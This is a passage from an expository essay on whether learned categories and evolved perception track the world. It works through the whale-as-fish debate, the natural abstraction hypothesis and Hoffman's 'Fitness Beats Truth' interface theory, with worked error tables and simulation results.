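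The comparison with Wallis's case is imperfect. Someone who has only the finished table of microbes can't recover what the laboratory discarded, whereas the user of a general-purpose model can often adapt it by giving it instructions and documents or by training it further. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can also learn something about how people use it, and can test and change it accordingly. These differences make an adequate model easier to obtain, but they don't always make it easier to judge whether a model is adequate. A user who adapts the model also changes how it is used, so the developer's tests apply less directly to the adapted version.

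Users who have a steady supply of similar tasks can test a model themselves. A hospital that wants a general-purpose model to summarise patients' notes can try it on a sample of those notes, with its own instructions, and have its doctors check the summaries. Someone who asks the same model a single question about a drug has no sample to check, and has to rely on how well the model answered other people's questions.

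## Are the boundaries of a concept correct or only convenient?

Learning theorists judge a learned rule against a true one, but for a concept like "fish" it is unclear what the true rule would be. Most English speakers today don't count whales as fish, but a few centuries ago most would have, and two people can agree about every detail of a whale's anatomy and still disagree about whether to call it a fish. If neither is wrong, we can't ask whether the boundary of a concept is correct, only whether it is useful.

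### Bleggs and rubes

In *Disguised Queries* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, imagines a factory worker who sorts objects from a conveyor belt. Blue egg-shaped objects are "bleggs" and red cubes are "rubes". The worker notices that bleggs are also furry, flexible and opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent. Then a purple egg-shaped object arrives. It isn't a blegg by the original definition, but it has all the other features of one, and the supervisor tells the worker to put it in the blegg bin.

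The bins are for sorting objects by the metal they contain. About 98 per cent of ordinary bleggs contain vanadium, a useful metal, and the other 2 per cent contain palladium, as rubes do. An object that looks like an ordinary blegg but contains palladium should therefore go in the rube bin. However, almost all bleggs glow faintly in the dark, and the ones with palladium glow as often as the rest, so anyone who wants to guess whether this object glows should treat it as a blegg. Yudkowsky concludes that "Is this object a blegg?" can stand in for different questions on different occasions, and that we would have no reason to care about the answer if it didn't stand in for any.

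*The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008), another of Yudkowsky's essays, pictures this geometrically. Each object is a point in a space with one dimension for every property. Bleggs form one cloud of points and rubes another, and someone who hears the word "blegg" can guess many properties at once because the word picks out a cloud. *Where to Draw the Boundary?* (2008) adds that a word is a communication signal, so it is a mistake to search for its hidden essence and more useful to find out which things belong together. In the same essay, though, Yudkowsky told anyone who counts dolphins as fish to "stop playing nitwit games" and take them off the list of fish.

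That remark fits awkwardly with the factory story. If the right answer about a palladium blegg depends on whether the questioner wants metal or light, then the right answer about a dolphin may also depend on what the questioner wants.

### King Solomon's whale

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander drew this more permissive conclusion in *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (2014). He imagined a time traveller who tells King Solomon that a whale is not a *dag*, the Hebrew word for fish, but a *behemah*, the word for animals like cows and sheep, citing genes and the whale's tiny hairs. Solomon replies that a *dag* is a finned creature that swims in the sea, and that he has used the word all his life. He only wants to know which ministry should handle whale oil. The Ministry of Dag is the obvious choice because it has ships on the coast, while the Ministry of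 Behemah has hunters on horseback inland.

Alexander agrees that Solomon could be wrong about whales, for example by claiming that they are as closely related to herring and salmon as those two are to each other. But Alexander holds that "there is no fact of the matter on whether a whale is a fish". Fish and mammals differ in where they live, how they breathe, what shape they are and which ancestors they have. Most animals match one group in nearly every respect, so it hardly matters which respect we use as the test. Whales match fish in some respects and mammals in others, so somebody has to choose which one decides, and biologists chose ancestry because they care about it.

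In 1818, a New York jury had to decide whether whales are fish. State law required fish oil to be inspected, and an inspector sued a merchant who had refused to pay the fee on some barrels of whale oil. The naturalist Samuel Mitchill testified that whales are not fish, but the jury found for the inspector. The legislature soon exempted whale oil, and it didn't need any new facts about whales to do so.

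Alexander compares the boundary of a category to a national border, which can be foolish or bad for everyone who lives near it but can't be factually incorrect. Similarly, a category of "fish" that contained herring, dragonflies and asteroids would be stupid because it would serve nobody's goals, but it would not be false. Some readers took this to mean that people can define words however they like, and Alexander later added a note rejecting that reading. According to the note, a bad definition can confuse people or help someone deceive them, and there are usually only a few plausible definitions given how the world is, with "worsening penalties" for moving away from them. This is a large concession, but Alexander doesn't explain where the penalties come from, or why we shouldn't call a boundary wrong when they are high enough.

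### What a boundary predicts

The blogger Zack Davis has an answer to both questions. Davis wrote *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019) as a reply to Alexander without saying so, and later explained this in *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context*. Alexander's note came about eight months after the reply.

Davis concedes that sailors in the ancient world had a good reason to want one word for salmon, sharks and dolphins, and that moving dolphins into a group with monkeys and horses would not necessarily have helped them. The same set of things can contain several real patterns, and a boundary is acceptable if it captures one of them. Someone who knows only that dolphins live in water can correctly guess that they have fins and a streamlined shape. But someone who guesses that dolphins lay eggs, because 97 per cent of known fish species do, will be wrong.

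Davis denies, however, that a person can redraw a boundary and go on making the same predictions. Suppose things called Foos have three measurements close to 1, 2 and 3, and an equal number of things called Quuxes have measurements close to 2, 4 and 6. Someone widens the word "Foo" to cover both, but promises to go on predicting 4 and 6 whenever the first measurement is 2. A person who really reasoned with the wider category would predict its averages, 3 and 4.5. Anyone who still predicts 4 and 6 has kept the old category in mind and changed only the label. So Alexander's point is strongest for words, which a community can reassign by agreement. It is weaker for a learned model of a concept, because changing the model changes what the learner expects.

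*Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (Davis, 2021) compares good and bad categories by squared error, the square of the gap between a guess and the truth. Suppose a computer picks a whole number from 1 to 8 at random. The best guess is 4.5, with an average squared error of 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even reduces the error only to 5, while learning whether it is in the lower or upper half reduces it to 1.25. Each fact rules out half the numbers, but only the second is much help to someone who wants to know how large the number is.

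The same method works for whales. The table below gives five features of ten animals, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The shark is a great white. Great whites and guppies both bear live young.

| Animal | Fins or flippers | Streamlined | Gills | Makes milk | Lays eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Trout | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Guppy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shark | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
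| Dolphin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whale | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Horse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Squirrel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Monkey | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose someone knows only an animal's group and has to guess each of its features. The guess that minimizes squared error is the proportion of the group that has the feature. For example, four of the six animals that live in water have gills, so the best guess for a water animal is 2/3. This is off by 1/3 for each of the four fish and by 2/3 for the dolphin and the whale, for a total squared error of 4/9 + 8/9 = 1.33. No land animal in the table has gills, so the guess for them is 0 and adds no error.

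The next table gives the total error for each feature under three ways of dividing the animals into two groups. The first divides them by habitat (water or land), the second by descent (mammal or not), and the third alphabetically, with the first five names (cow to monkey) in one group and the rest in the other.

| Feature | No groups | Habitat | Descent | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fins or flippers | 2.40 | 0 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
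| Streamlined | 2.40 | 0 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Gills | 2.40 | 1.33 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Makes milk | 2.40 | 1.33 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Lays eggs | 1.60 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Total | 11.20 | 4.00 | 3.67 | 9.20 |

Habitat predicts fins and body shape perfectly, and descent predicts gills and milk perfectly. Descent has a slightly lower total, but this means little because the totals depend on which features are in the table. Without the milk column, the total would be 2.67 for habitat and 3.67 for descent. A sailor and a vet could reasonably want different columns, so Alexander is right that the animals alone don't determine which of these two groupings to use.

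Alphabetical grouping does much worse than either, with or without the milk column. It beats habitat at predicting eggs only by accident, because there are just ten animals. Someone compiling an index would still want it, because an index depends on spelling, which isn't in the table. But it is a bad grouping for predicting the features that are in the table, and no change of definition will make it better. This is the kind of penalty that Alexander's note mentions.

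The dispute about whales also depends on having only two groups. If dolphins and whales have a group separate from fish and land mammals, the total error falls to 1.00, all of it from eggs. More groups are not always better, though. Ten groups of one animal each would bring the error to zero but would be no help with an eleventh animal.

Ancestry doesn't provide as clear a boundary as people often suppose, either. According to iNaturalist's *What is a fish*, trout are more closely related to humans than to sharks, so the four fish in the table don't make up a complete branch of the family tree. The oldest split among the ten animals separates the shark from the other nine. Grouping them that way gives a total error of 10.00, worse than grouping them alphabetically, although it would predict very well which animals have bones. According to a letter in the review Inference, some evolutionary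 biologists use "fish" for the whole branch of animals with jaws, which includes whales and cows.

### How purposes enter

Davis agrees that good categories depend partly on what people value. *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* uses the example of a factory whose objects have scores for blueness and egg shape, and some of which contain vanadium. With no information about an object, the expected squared error is about 13.63. Learning whether it is a blegg, a rube or something else reduces the error to 1.38. If the category boundaries are redrawn with odd bulges and gaps, learning the category reduces the error only to 4.12. A factory that doesn't care about colour can leave blueness out of the calculation, which lowers the starting error to 6.94. The original categories still reduce it further than the irregular ones do, to 0.69 rather than 1.81.

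People's values determine which features count and how much, but once they have chosen, how well a boundary predicts depends on what the objects are like. Davis gives the example of poison. A chemist with no interest in human health would have no reason to group cyanide with hemlock. People do have a reason, and given that reason, which substances belong in the group is a matter of fact. A forager's concept of a poisonous mushroom also depends on human interests, but the forager can still be badly wrong about where its boundary lies.

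This is close to judging a category by its adequacy for purpose, but Davis distrusts some purposes. Suppose the engineer who programs the sorting machine also owns part of the company that supplies the objects. The factory pays 2 dollars for each object the machine labels a blegg and 1 dollar for each rube, so the engineer can make money by stretching the boundary of "blegg". The new boundary serves the engineer's purpose, but only because the factory pays for vanadium it doesn't get. Davis concludes that people who prefer a boundary that predicts worse are usually trying to deceive someone, possibly themselves.

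That conclusion seems too strong as a general rule. People often accept a rough boundary because it is easy to agree on, such as a fixed voting age, and nobody is deceived if everyone knows the rule. In *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*, Davis already accepts that speakers may settle on an obvious boundary even if it is somewhat less accurate. Davis and Alexander still disagree about whether kindness can justify moving a boundary. Alexander thinks that sparing people distress can be a good enough reason. Davis compares this to leaving Mount Everest off a map because a relative died climbing it. The comparison works best when the people using the map don't know about the omission. If they do know, they can allow for it, though they will still need another way to find the mountain.

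Yudkowsky's remark about dolphins has fewer defenders. His colleague Nate Soares later argued that "fish" most naturally covers everything that swims, including dolphins. In *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*, Davis disagreed with much of Soares's argument but accepted that more than one system of categories can be legitimate and that Yudkowsky's dismissal was flawed.

### Natural kinds

Philosophers have debated a version of this question for longer. They call a category a natural kind if it reflects a division in the world and not just how we habitually classify things. Chemical elements are the usual example. All gold atoms, and no others, have 79 protons. Categories in biology rarely have such clear boundaries, because members vary and species change.

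From the 1980s onwards, the American philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser account, in which a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. A member can lack a few of the properties, as the purple blegg does. The mechanism gives us a reason to expect the pattern to continue in cases nobody has seen. If bleggs were furry only by coincidence, the next one might well be smooth.

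Both ways of grouping a whale pass Boyd's test. Mammals make milk and have hair because they inherited these traits from common ancestors. Swimming animals tend to be streamlined because water resists movement, so natural selection has favoured similar shapes in unrelated lines. But this selection explains only features connected with life in water, while inheritance can explain almost any feature, including ones biologists haven't looked at yet. In *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* (2021), Davis similarly argues that finned swimming animals stop forming a distinct group as we consider more features.

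Grouping animals by descent predicts more of their features, which is a good reason to prefer it when we don't know what we will want to predict. The reason isn't decisive, because it assumes some way of counting features, and Davis admits that nobody has a clear way to list all the properties of a thing. A whale's DNA contains many details that follow ancestry, but a ship's cook may never need any of them. Boyd also made kinds partly relative to interests, since he held that a kind is natural for a particular field of inquiry if it helps people in that field explain and predict.

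The British philosopher John Dupré went further, in a view he called promiscuous realism. Dupré holds that there are many ways to sort living things, that each can reflect real similarities, and that none is uniquely correct. A biologist's categories suit questions about evolution, and a cook's or a fisherman's suit other questions equally well. The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?*, an excerpt from an essay by Dupré, applies this view to whales. Dupré thinks whales used to be fish and now are not, because people changed how they use the word "fish". When the word included whales, people were right to call whales fish. The usage later changed, for what Dupré considers bad reasons, and people are now right to say that whales aren't fish.

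One might object that this is not realism, since whales stopped being fish without changing. Dupré can reply that usage determines only which group the word "fish" picks out. The similarities within each group existed before anyone named it, which separates the fisherman's grouping from the alphabetical one. The reply seems right, but it makes Dupré's view hard to distinguish from Alexander's with the note added. The main difference is that Dupré emphasizes that the similarities are real, while Alexander emphasizes that we choose between them.

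### The natural abstraction hypothesis

If many sortings are each right, two learners could have quite different concepts without either being mistaken. AI safety researcher John Wentworth has conjectured that this happens less than one might expect. In his natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in 2021, he proposed that for most physical systems, a short summary contains nearly everything that matters to things far away from the system. He also proposed that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday life, and that a wide variety of other learners would arrive at roughly the same ones.

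A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but their individual movements have almost no effect on anything across the room. A few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, give an observer there nearly all the useful information about the gas. Any learner that has to predict the effects of gases with limited memory would do well to track those quantities, whatever its other goals.

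The corresponding idea for categories is that a good category accounts for the connections between features. If we know that an animal in the table is a mammal, we can still infer from its flippers that it is streamlined, so "mammal" leaves a connection unexplained. If we know only that it lives in water, we can still infer from its gills that it makes no milk. But once we know whether it is a fish, a land mammal, or a whale or dolphin, learning one feature doesn't help us predict any other. This test selects the three-way grouping regardless of whether anyone is more interested in fins or in milk, although someone still had to choose which features to include in the table.

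Wentworth and David Lorell later proved a theorem about when such a category must be available to other learners. It has two conditions, which bleggs roughly meet. First, once we know that an object is a blegg, knowing its colour doesn't help us predict its shape any better. Second, either feature alone is nearly enough to identify a blegg. In Davis's version of the factory, for instance, an object with a high score for egg shape is 96 per cent likely to be a blegg. A second learner might make the same predictions about the objects but organize its knowledge differently. Whatever it uses to account for the connection between colour and shape must still contain, at least approximately, information about whether an object is a blegg. We could therefore translate our concept into its terms. The theorem doesn't show that real learners will make the same predictions, or that most everyday concepts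 meet the two conditions.

The way people classify animals gives some evidence for the hypothesis. Wentworth points out that a child can learn a word like "dog" from a handful of examples, which would be hard if the child had to consider every possible way of grouping animals. The biologist Ernst Mayr reported that a people in the mountains of New Guinea had 136 names for the 137 bird species he distinguished there. People agree less about larger groups. For example, the anthropologist Ralph Bulmer found that another New Guinea people, the Karam, did not count the cassowary, a large flightless bird, as a bird. People also draw the boundary of "fish" in different places, as we would expect for a larger group.

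But all of these learners have human brains and senses, so their agreement is weak evidence about learners in general. Separately trained neural networks also often develop similar internal representations, but many of them learned from photographs and text that people made, and may have picked up human categories that way. A learner with different senses and no human data would be a better test. In a 2023 review, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner also criticized the research programme for having few experiments, and argued that the theorems Wentworth had proved by then did not establish the main claims.

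Even if the hypothesis is true, it leaves some room for choice. A comment on *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* suggests that natural concepts are separate points with gaps between them, and that speakers converge on these points because they stand out. People could then choose between "swimming animal" and "mammal", but few would settle on anything in between. But the gaps may exist partly because intermediate cases have died out. Whales descend from land mammals, and if all the animals that linked the two were still alive, they would form a nearly continuous series from four-legged land animals to whales. Anyone grouping animals by whether they swim would then have to choose where in the series to draw the line.

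## Does selection for success favour seeing the world as it is?

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, doubts even the assumption behind the dispute about whales that everyone sees the same animal, with the same fins and streamlined shape. According to his interface theory of perception, natural selection shaped the senses to guide useful behaviour, and the colours, shapes and distances people perceive almost certainly don't match anything in the world itself.

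Hoffman compares perception to the desktop of a computer. A file may appear as a blue rectangular icon, but nothing inside the computer is blue or rectangular. The icon is useful because it hides the circuits, and a screen that displayed every voltage would make it harder to write a letter. In *Probing the interface theory of perception*, a reply to their critics, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015) apply the comparison even to the brain, arguing that neurons are symbols in the human interface and don't cause anything.

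Most vision scientists think that selection favours accurate perception. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, quotes a textbook by Stephen Palmer, who writes that vision "is useful precisely because it is so accurate". Natural selection favours a perceptual system only for the behaviour it leads to, so evolution is a fairly pure test of whether selecting for usefulness also produces correctness.

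### The frog and the salt pools

In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) explain the theory with an imaginary frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. There are eleven pools, numbered from freshest to saltiest, and laying eggs in them earns the frog 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0 points respectively. The frog has only two percepts, red and green.

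If pools 1 to 6 look red and pools 7 to 11 look green, the red pools are worth 11 points on average and the green ones 9.2, so the frog will choose red. If instead the five middle pools look green and the rest look red, the frog will choose green and earn 17.6 on average. Frogs that see the pools the second way will leave more offspring, although they can't tell a very fresh pool from a very salty one.

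The example works because the payoff rises and then falls. If saltier pools were always better, the frog would do best with percepts that followed the order of saltiness. Prakash and colleagues argue that payoffs usually rise and fall, because a body needs to keep its water, salt and oxygen within limits. They add that hardly any of the mathematically possible payoff functions rise or fall steadily. If the eleven pools all had different payoffs, for instance, only two of the roughly 40 million possible orders would rise or fall steadily with saltiness.

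The argument about limits is reasonable, but the count proves little. In most of those 40 million orders, payoffs jump up and down from one pool to the next, so a band of green pools in the middle would be no use there either. As Berke and colleagues point out, an animal has no reason to perceive saltiness at all unless similar pools tend to have similar payoffs.

It is also unclear whether the successful frog sees anything falsely. Hoffman's group counts perception as veridical only if it preserves structure in the world, such as the order of pools by saltiness. The frog's percepts fail this test because the frog sees red at both ends of the scale. But when the frog sees green, the pool is moderately salty. If veridical perception only has to match the world in the respects it represents, as a black-and-white photograph does, the frog's percepts may pass.

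Both ways of colouring the pools put six under red and five under green. If the frog meets every pool equally often, the two colourings carry equal information and differ only in which pools they separate, like Davis's two ways of halving the numbers from 1 to 8. In *When Does Less Information Pay?*, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of difference by comparing all 15 ways of grouping four equally likely states of a world, using three yes-or-no tasks. For one task, a grouping with 1 bit of information (enough to answer one evenly balanced yes-or-no question) allowed 100 per cent correct answers, while another with 1.5 bits allowed only 75 per cent.

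However, a grouping that kept all of another's distinctions and added more never had a lower best score. It did better in 90 of 135 comparisons and equally well in the other 45. This follows from a general result in decision theory, since an agent can always ignore a distinction it doesn't need. So the frog gains from using its two percepts well, not from ignorance as such. With three percepts, for fresh, middling and salty pools, it could earn the same 17.6 points and also get the order right. Hoffman's 2016 summary, *The Interface Theory of Perception*, limits its claim to perceptions "of equal complexity", and an animal may well need more energy for an extra percept.

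The philosopher Jonathan Cohen objected that an animal whose percepts follow payoffs is perceiving the payoffs truthfully. Hoffman and colleagues reply that payoffs are not features of the world, because they would disappear if the organism did. But nothing would be poisonous without organisms either, and foragers can still be wrong about what is poisonous. Their better reply is that a person looking at a bottle seems to see something brown and shiny, and a payoff is neither.

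### The "Fitness Beats Truth" theorem

Hoffman's group supported the theory first with simulations and later with a theorem about two ways of using an ambiguous signal. An animal with the "Truth" strategy works out the most likely state of the world from the signal and acts as if it were the actual one. An animal with the "Fitness-only" strategy works out the average payoff for each signal, weighting every possible state by its probability, and chooses the signal with the highest average.

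Prakash and colleagues illustrate the difference with three foods and two signals, which they leave unnamed. Here the foods are nuts, roots and leaves, and the signals are a sweet smell and a musty one. The foods have prior probabilities of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7, and payoffs of 20, 4 and 3. Roots smell sweet three times in four, and nuts and leaves smell musty three times in four. The table shows what an animal would meet, on average, in 28 pieces of food.

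| Food | Payoff | Pieces | Smell sweet | Smell musty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuts | 20 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Roots | 4 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Leaves | 3 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| All foods | | 28 | 13 | 15 |
| Average payoff | | | 5 | 6.6 |

Suppose an animal has to choose between a sweet piece and a musty piece. The Truth animal reasons that the sweet piece is most likely a root, since 9 of the 13 sweet pieces are, and that the musty piece is most likely a leaf. Roots are worth more than leaves, so it takes the sweet piece. On average, it earns

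(1 × 20 + 9 × 4 + 3 × 3) / 13 = 5.

The Fitness-only animal compares this with the average for musty pieces,

(3 × 20 + 3 × 4 + 9 × 3) / 15 = 6.6,

and takes the musty piece. No other way of guessing would identify foods correctly more often than the Truth animal's, which is right 18 times in 28, but the animal still picks the worse signal every time. The result depends on how valuable nuts are. If they were worth less than 7, both animals would choose the sweet piece.

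The theorem itself concerns animals that compete for territories, each of which gives off a signal. It states that if |X| is the number of perceptual states an animal can have, then, over all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, the chance that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least

(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1).

Strict domination means that in a very large population Fitness-only eventually drives Truth to extinction. The lower bound on the probability of strict domination is 50 per cent for five perceptual states and 90 per cent for 21, and it approaches 100 per cent as the number of states grows. The bound is negative for the two signals in the food example, and therefore uninformative.

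The proof begins with Fitness-only's favourite territory, which by definition has the highest expected payoff, so Truth's favourite can't have a higher one. If the two favourites differ, Fitness-only does better than Truth against either kind of opponent. Against a Truth animal, it always gets the best territory. Against another Fitness-only animal, it gets the best territory half the time and the second best otherwise, which is still better on average than Truth's favourite. Fitness-only might fail to dominate only when the favourites are the same.

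To estimate how often that happens, Prakash and colleagues count n ways for the favourites to coincide, where n = |X|, and divide by n(n − 1)/2, the number of pairs of territories. Subtracting the result, 2/(n − 1), from 1 gives the bound.

This last step is weak. The number n(n − 1)/2 counts only pairs of different territories, so it leaves out the cases in which the favourites coincide. With two territories, the formula gives a "probability" of 2. If each strategy picked its favourite at random and independently, the chance of a match would be 1/n, which would make the bound higher. But the two strategies don't choose independently, because both respond to the same signals, probabilities and payoffs. If every food in the example had its own smell, they would always agree. More perceptual states can also bring the strategies closer together. When each percept covers only similar states with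 similar payoffs, the payoff of the likeliest state is close to the average, and Truth loses very little.

### What the Truth animal throws away

The Truth animal has the information it needs to choose well but doesn't use it. It can work out that a musty piece of food is a nut one time in five, but ignores this because a leaf is more likely. Nuts are never the most likely food, so the animal behaves as if they didn't exist. A mushroom forager who reasoned this way would keep eating dark caps in the home forest, however deadly the poisonous ones were, because nearly all of them are edible.

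The Fitness-only animal uses the probabilities of all the states of the world, and these need to be reasonably accurate. If the animal believed that nuts made up less than about 3 per cent of its food, when the true figure is 14 per cent, it would choose the sweet piece and earn 5, just as the Truth animal does. An agent that keeps its full beliefs about the world and maximises its expected payoff is the Fitness-only agent. So the theorem shows that it is a mistake to discard everything except the likeliest state, not that true beliefs are a handicap.

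Prakash and colleagues come close to this point when they remark that Fitness-only averages over all possible states of the world, and compare this to the way statisticians average over models. Hoffman and Singh (2012) had earlier reinterpreted Bayesian decision theory, the standard account of how to combine beliefs with payoffs, as a way of evaluating expected fitness rather than estimating truth. But in that theory an agent uses its beliefs about the world to evaluate expected payoffs, so estimating truth and evaluating fitness aren't alternatives.

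*On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) calls the basic result circular, because it amounts to the claim that evolution favours whatever improves fitness. Another critic, Hummel, objected that the versions of veridical perception the theory rejects are straw men. Hoffman's group replies in the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception* that its simulations covered an exhaustive classification of what "veridical perception" could mean. But that classification deals with how percepts correspond to the world, not with what an animal should do when uncertain, so it doesn't help with the problem of the discarded probabilities.

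Prakash and colleagues define Truth as choosing the likeliest state because that gives the best chance of being exactly right, and because people usually see one definite scene rather than a range of possibilities. They also treat the argument as conditional. The abstract of the published version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), starts by assuming that perception involves inferring states of the objective world, an assumption that Hoffman's group rejects. But then they need another account of Fitness-only, because it makes the same inference in their proof.

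A better defence is that an animal could behave like the Fitness-only agent without having any beliefs about food. Selection could give it a liking for musty smells. As long as the payoffs stay the same, this animal will do exactly as well as one that knows all the probabilities.

The Fitness-only animal will do worse if the payoffs change. Suppose it is short of a vitamin that only roots contain. Sweet pieces are roots 69 per cent of the time and musty pieces only 20 per cent, so its liking for musty smells becomes a hindrance. An animal that knows the probabilities can immediately work out which smell to prefer. Prakash and colleagues say that their theorem also covers changing payoffs, because both strategies face the same payoffs at any moment. But the Fitness-only animal must either recalculate its averages each time the payoffs change, which requires the probabilities, or acquire a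 separate set of likings for every need.

### One set of percepts, many tasks

The frog has more than one need too. Berke and colleagues suppose that it also eats fly larvae, and that the most nutritious larvae live in fresh water. For example, say the frog scores 19, 20, 15, 10 and 2 points for feeding at the five freshest pools, and the other pools have no food. The table gives the frog's average score under three ways of colouring the pools, if it can always choose between a red pool and a green one.

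| Percepts | Eggs | Food | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pools 4–8 green, the rest red | 17.6 | 9.0 | 26.6 |
| Pools 1–3 red, the rest green | 12.5 | 18.0 | 30.5 |
| Pools 1–6 red, the rest green | 11.0 | 11.0 | 22.0 |

The percepts that suited egg-laying are no longer the best. The frog does better if it can tell the three freshest pools from the rest, and this division preserves the order of saltiness. But preserving the order isn't enough, because the nearly even split also preserves it and does worst of all. Averaging the payoffs of the two tasks wouldn't help either, because pools 3 and 4 would then look best, although pool 6 is best for eggs and pool 2 for food.

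Berke and colleagues used simulated evolution to test the effect of multiple tasks. Their world had 11 resources in a fixed order, and each agent saw every resource as either red or green. They defined a perceptual system as veridical if it preserved the order, so that all the red resources came before all the green ones or the other way round. Only about 1 per cent of the 2,048 possible systems meet this definition.

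Each run began with 1,000 agents that had random perceptual systems. In each generation, every agent made 100 choices, each among 2 to 11 resources. The agent knew which payoff function applied, worked out which colour, red or green, was worth more on average, and took a resource of that colour. Agents then had offspring in proportion to their total payoff, with a small chance of mutation. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of payoff functions. They left out functions that only rose or only fell, since these would have favoured order-preserving perception from the start.

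With one payoff function, a non-veridical system was the most common at the end of 92 per cent of the runs, much as Hoffman's group had found. The other 8 per cent mostly had lopsided payoffs, for which the most profitable division happened to preserve the order. A veridical system was the most common at the end of 12 per cent of runs with five payoff functions, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000. In the runs with 2,000 functions, 82 per cent of the final agents divided the scale as evenly as they could, into five and six.

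An animal may not need thousands of tasks if the ones it has differ enough. In further simulations with only two payoff functions, every run ended with a veridical system when the functions overlapped by 10 to 11 per cent. When they overlapped by about half, 91 per cent of runs did, and when they were almost identical, only about 10 per cent did.

The result assumes that what an agent perceives doesn't change with its goal. The frog can act differently when it is hungry, but a pool that looks red when it wants to lay eggs still looks red when it wants to eat. If the frog could switch between the colourings in the first two rows of the table, it would earn 35.6 points and not need a compromise. It would earn the same score without switching if it had a third colour, so that fresh, middling and salty pools all looked different. Berke and colleagues argue that human vision is inflexible in this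 way, citing illusions that persist after people learn the truth about them. They acknowledge that the issue is controversial and present their conclusion as conditional on perception not changing with the goal.

Hoffman and Singh considered multiple payoff functions in 2012. They saw no reason in principle why adding more should produce veridical perception, but left the question open until someone built detailed models. Berke and colleagues have since built models that give such a reason, at least for inflexible perception. They accept that an animal with few goals, perhaps a dung beetle, may still have the kind of perception Hoffman describes.

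They also conclude that people "perceive the world as it is, after all", which goes beyond what the simulations can establish. An agent that can tell only the lower half of a scale from the upper half perceives very little of the world. The simulations show that varied tasks favour percepts that preserve the scale's order, but they assume that the scale exists. They therefore can't test the more radical part of Hoffman's claim, that saltiness, distance and time belong to the human interface rather than to the world. The earlier simulations by Hoffman's group can't test it either, because they assumed that a scale of resources exists.

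*Between Interface and Truth* (2026) develops a mathematical theory of agents that use the same fixed percepts for many tasks. It concludes that selection preserves exactly the distinctions between states of the world that the tasks require. If no task requires the frog to tell pool 10 from pool 11, the theory gives no reason to expect that it will. This conclusion is more modest than the claim that selection favours truth in general, and it resembles theorems about planning that also link many tasks to accuracy.

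### Combining two senses

While Berke and colleagues vary the number of tasks, the philosopher Manolo Martínez varies how many sources of information an animal uses for a single task. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), he accepts Hoffman's claim that payoffs usually rise and fall. He thinks the interface result is special because Hoffman's agents choose using only one cue.

Martínez first reproduces the result. An agent senses a quantity between 0 and 1 for each resource, reduces it to one of four signals in a fixed ranking, and always takes the resource with the highest-ranked signal. When the payoff peaks in the middle of the scale, the agent earns 0.48 on average with the best order-preserving signals and 0.67 with the best interface signals. Part of the gap comes from the choice rule, which makes an agent with order-preserving signals prefer the top of the scale even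 when the best resources are in the middle, like a shopper who takes black bananas over yellow ones because they are riper.

The second model is based on bark beetles, which choose trees by smell and bark colour. In the model, the good trees are dark ones with a weak smell and light ones with a strong smell. The beetle senses smell and colour separately and has to combine them. With smell signals that follow the payoffs for light trees alone, it earns 0.40, because the signals are nearly useless for dark trees. With signals that mark both weak and strong smells as good, it earns 0.44, because it is led to many of the wrong trees. With signals that track the strength of the smell, it earns 0.66, since it can look for the weakest smell among dark trees and the strongest among light ones.

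So an accurate sense of smell serves the beetle best, because smell alone doesn't show whether a tree is good. Accuracy loses this advantage if the two payoff peaks are within roughly one standard deviation of each other, because bark colour then makes little difference. It might also lose the advantage if the beetle had a single sense that responded to smell and colour together. Such a sense could respond directly to good trees, and the beetle would never need to know how strong the smell was.

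### Truth about relations

Even if a percept doesn't resemble its object, the relations between percepts may match the relations between objects. The psychologist Shimon Edelman made this case in one of the original commentaries on the interface theory. Edelman (2014), in *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots*, agrees with Hoffman that nothing in the brain resembles a car, and that it makes no sense to ask whether the taste of a molecule is true. But Edelman thinks that perception can still be truthful in at least three ways:

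- It can respond in the same way to the same thing, as when someone recognises a familiar face despite changes in its appearance.
- It can preserve the order of similarities. Two ripe bananas look more alike than a ripe one and an unripe one, and they are.
- It can preserve relations of cause and effect. A person who takes lightning to be the cause of thunder is right, even without knowing what either of them really is.

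Edelman also suggests how perceived similarity could evolve. A new sense is probably so crude at first that only large changes in the world affect it. If selection gradually makes it more sensitive, small changes in the world will come to produce small changes in the percept, so things that are nearly alike will look nearly alike. Edelman claims this only for fairly similar things, so perceived similarity shouldn't be expected to be reliable for colours as different as orange and blue.

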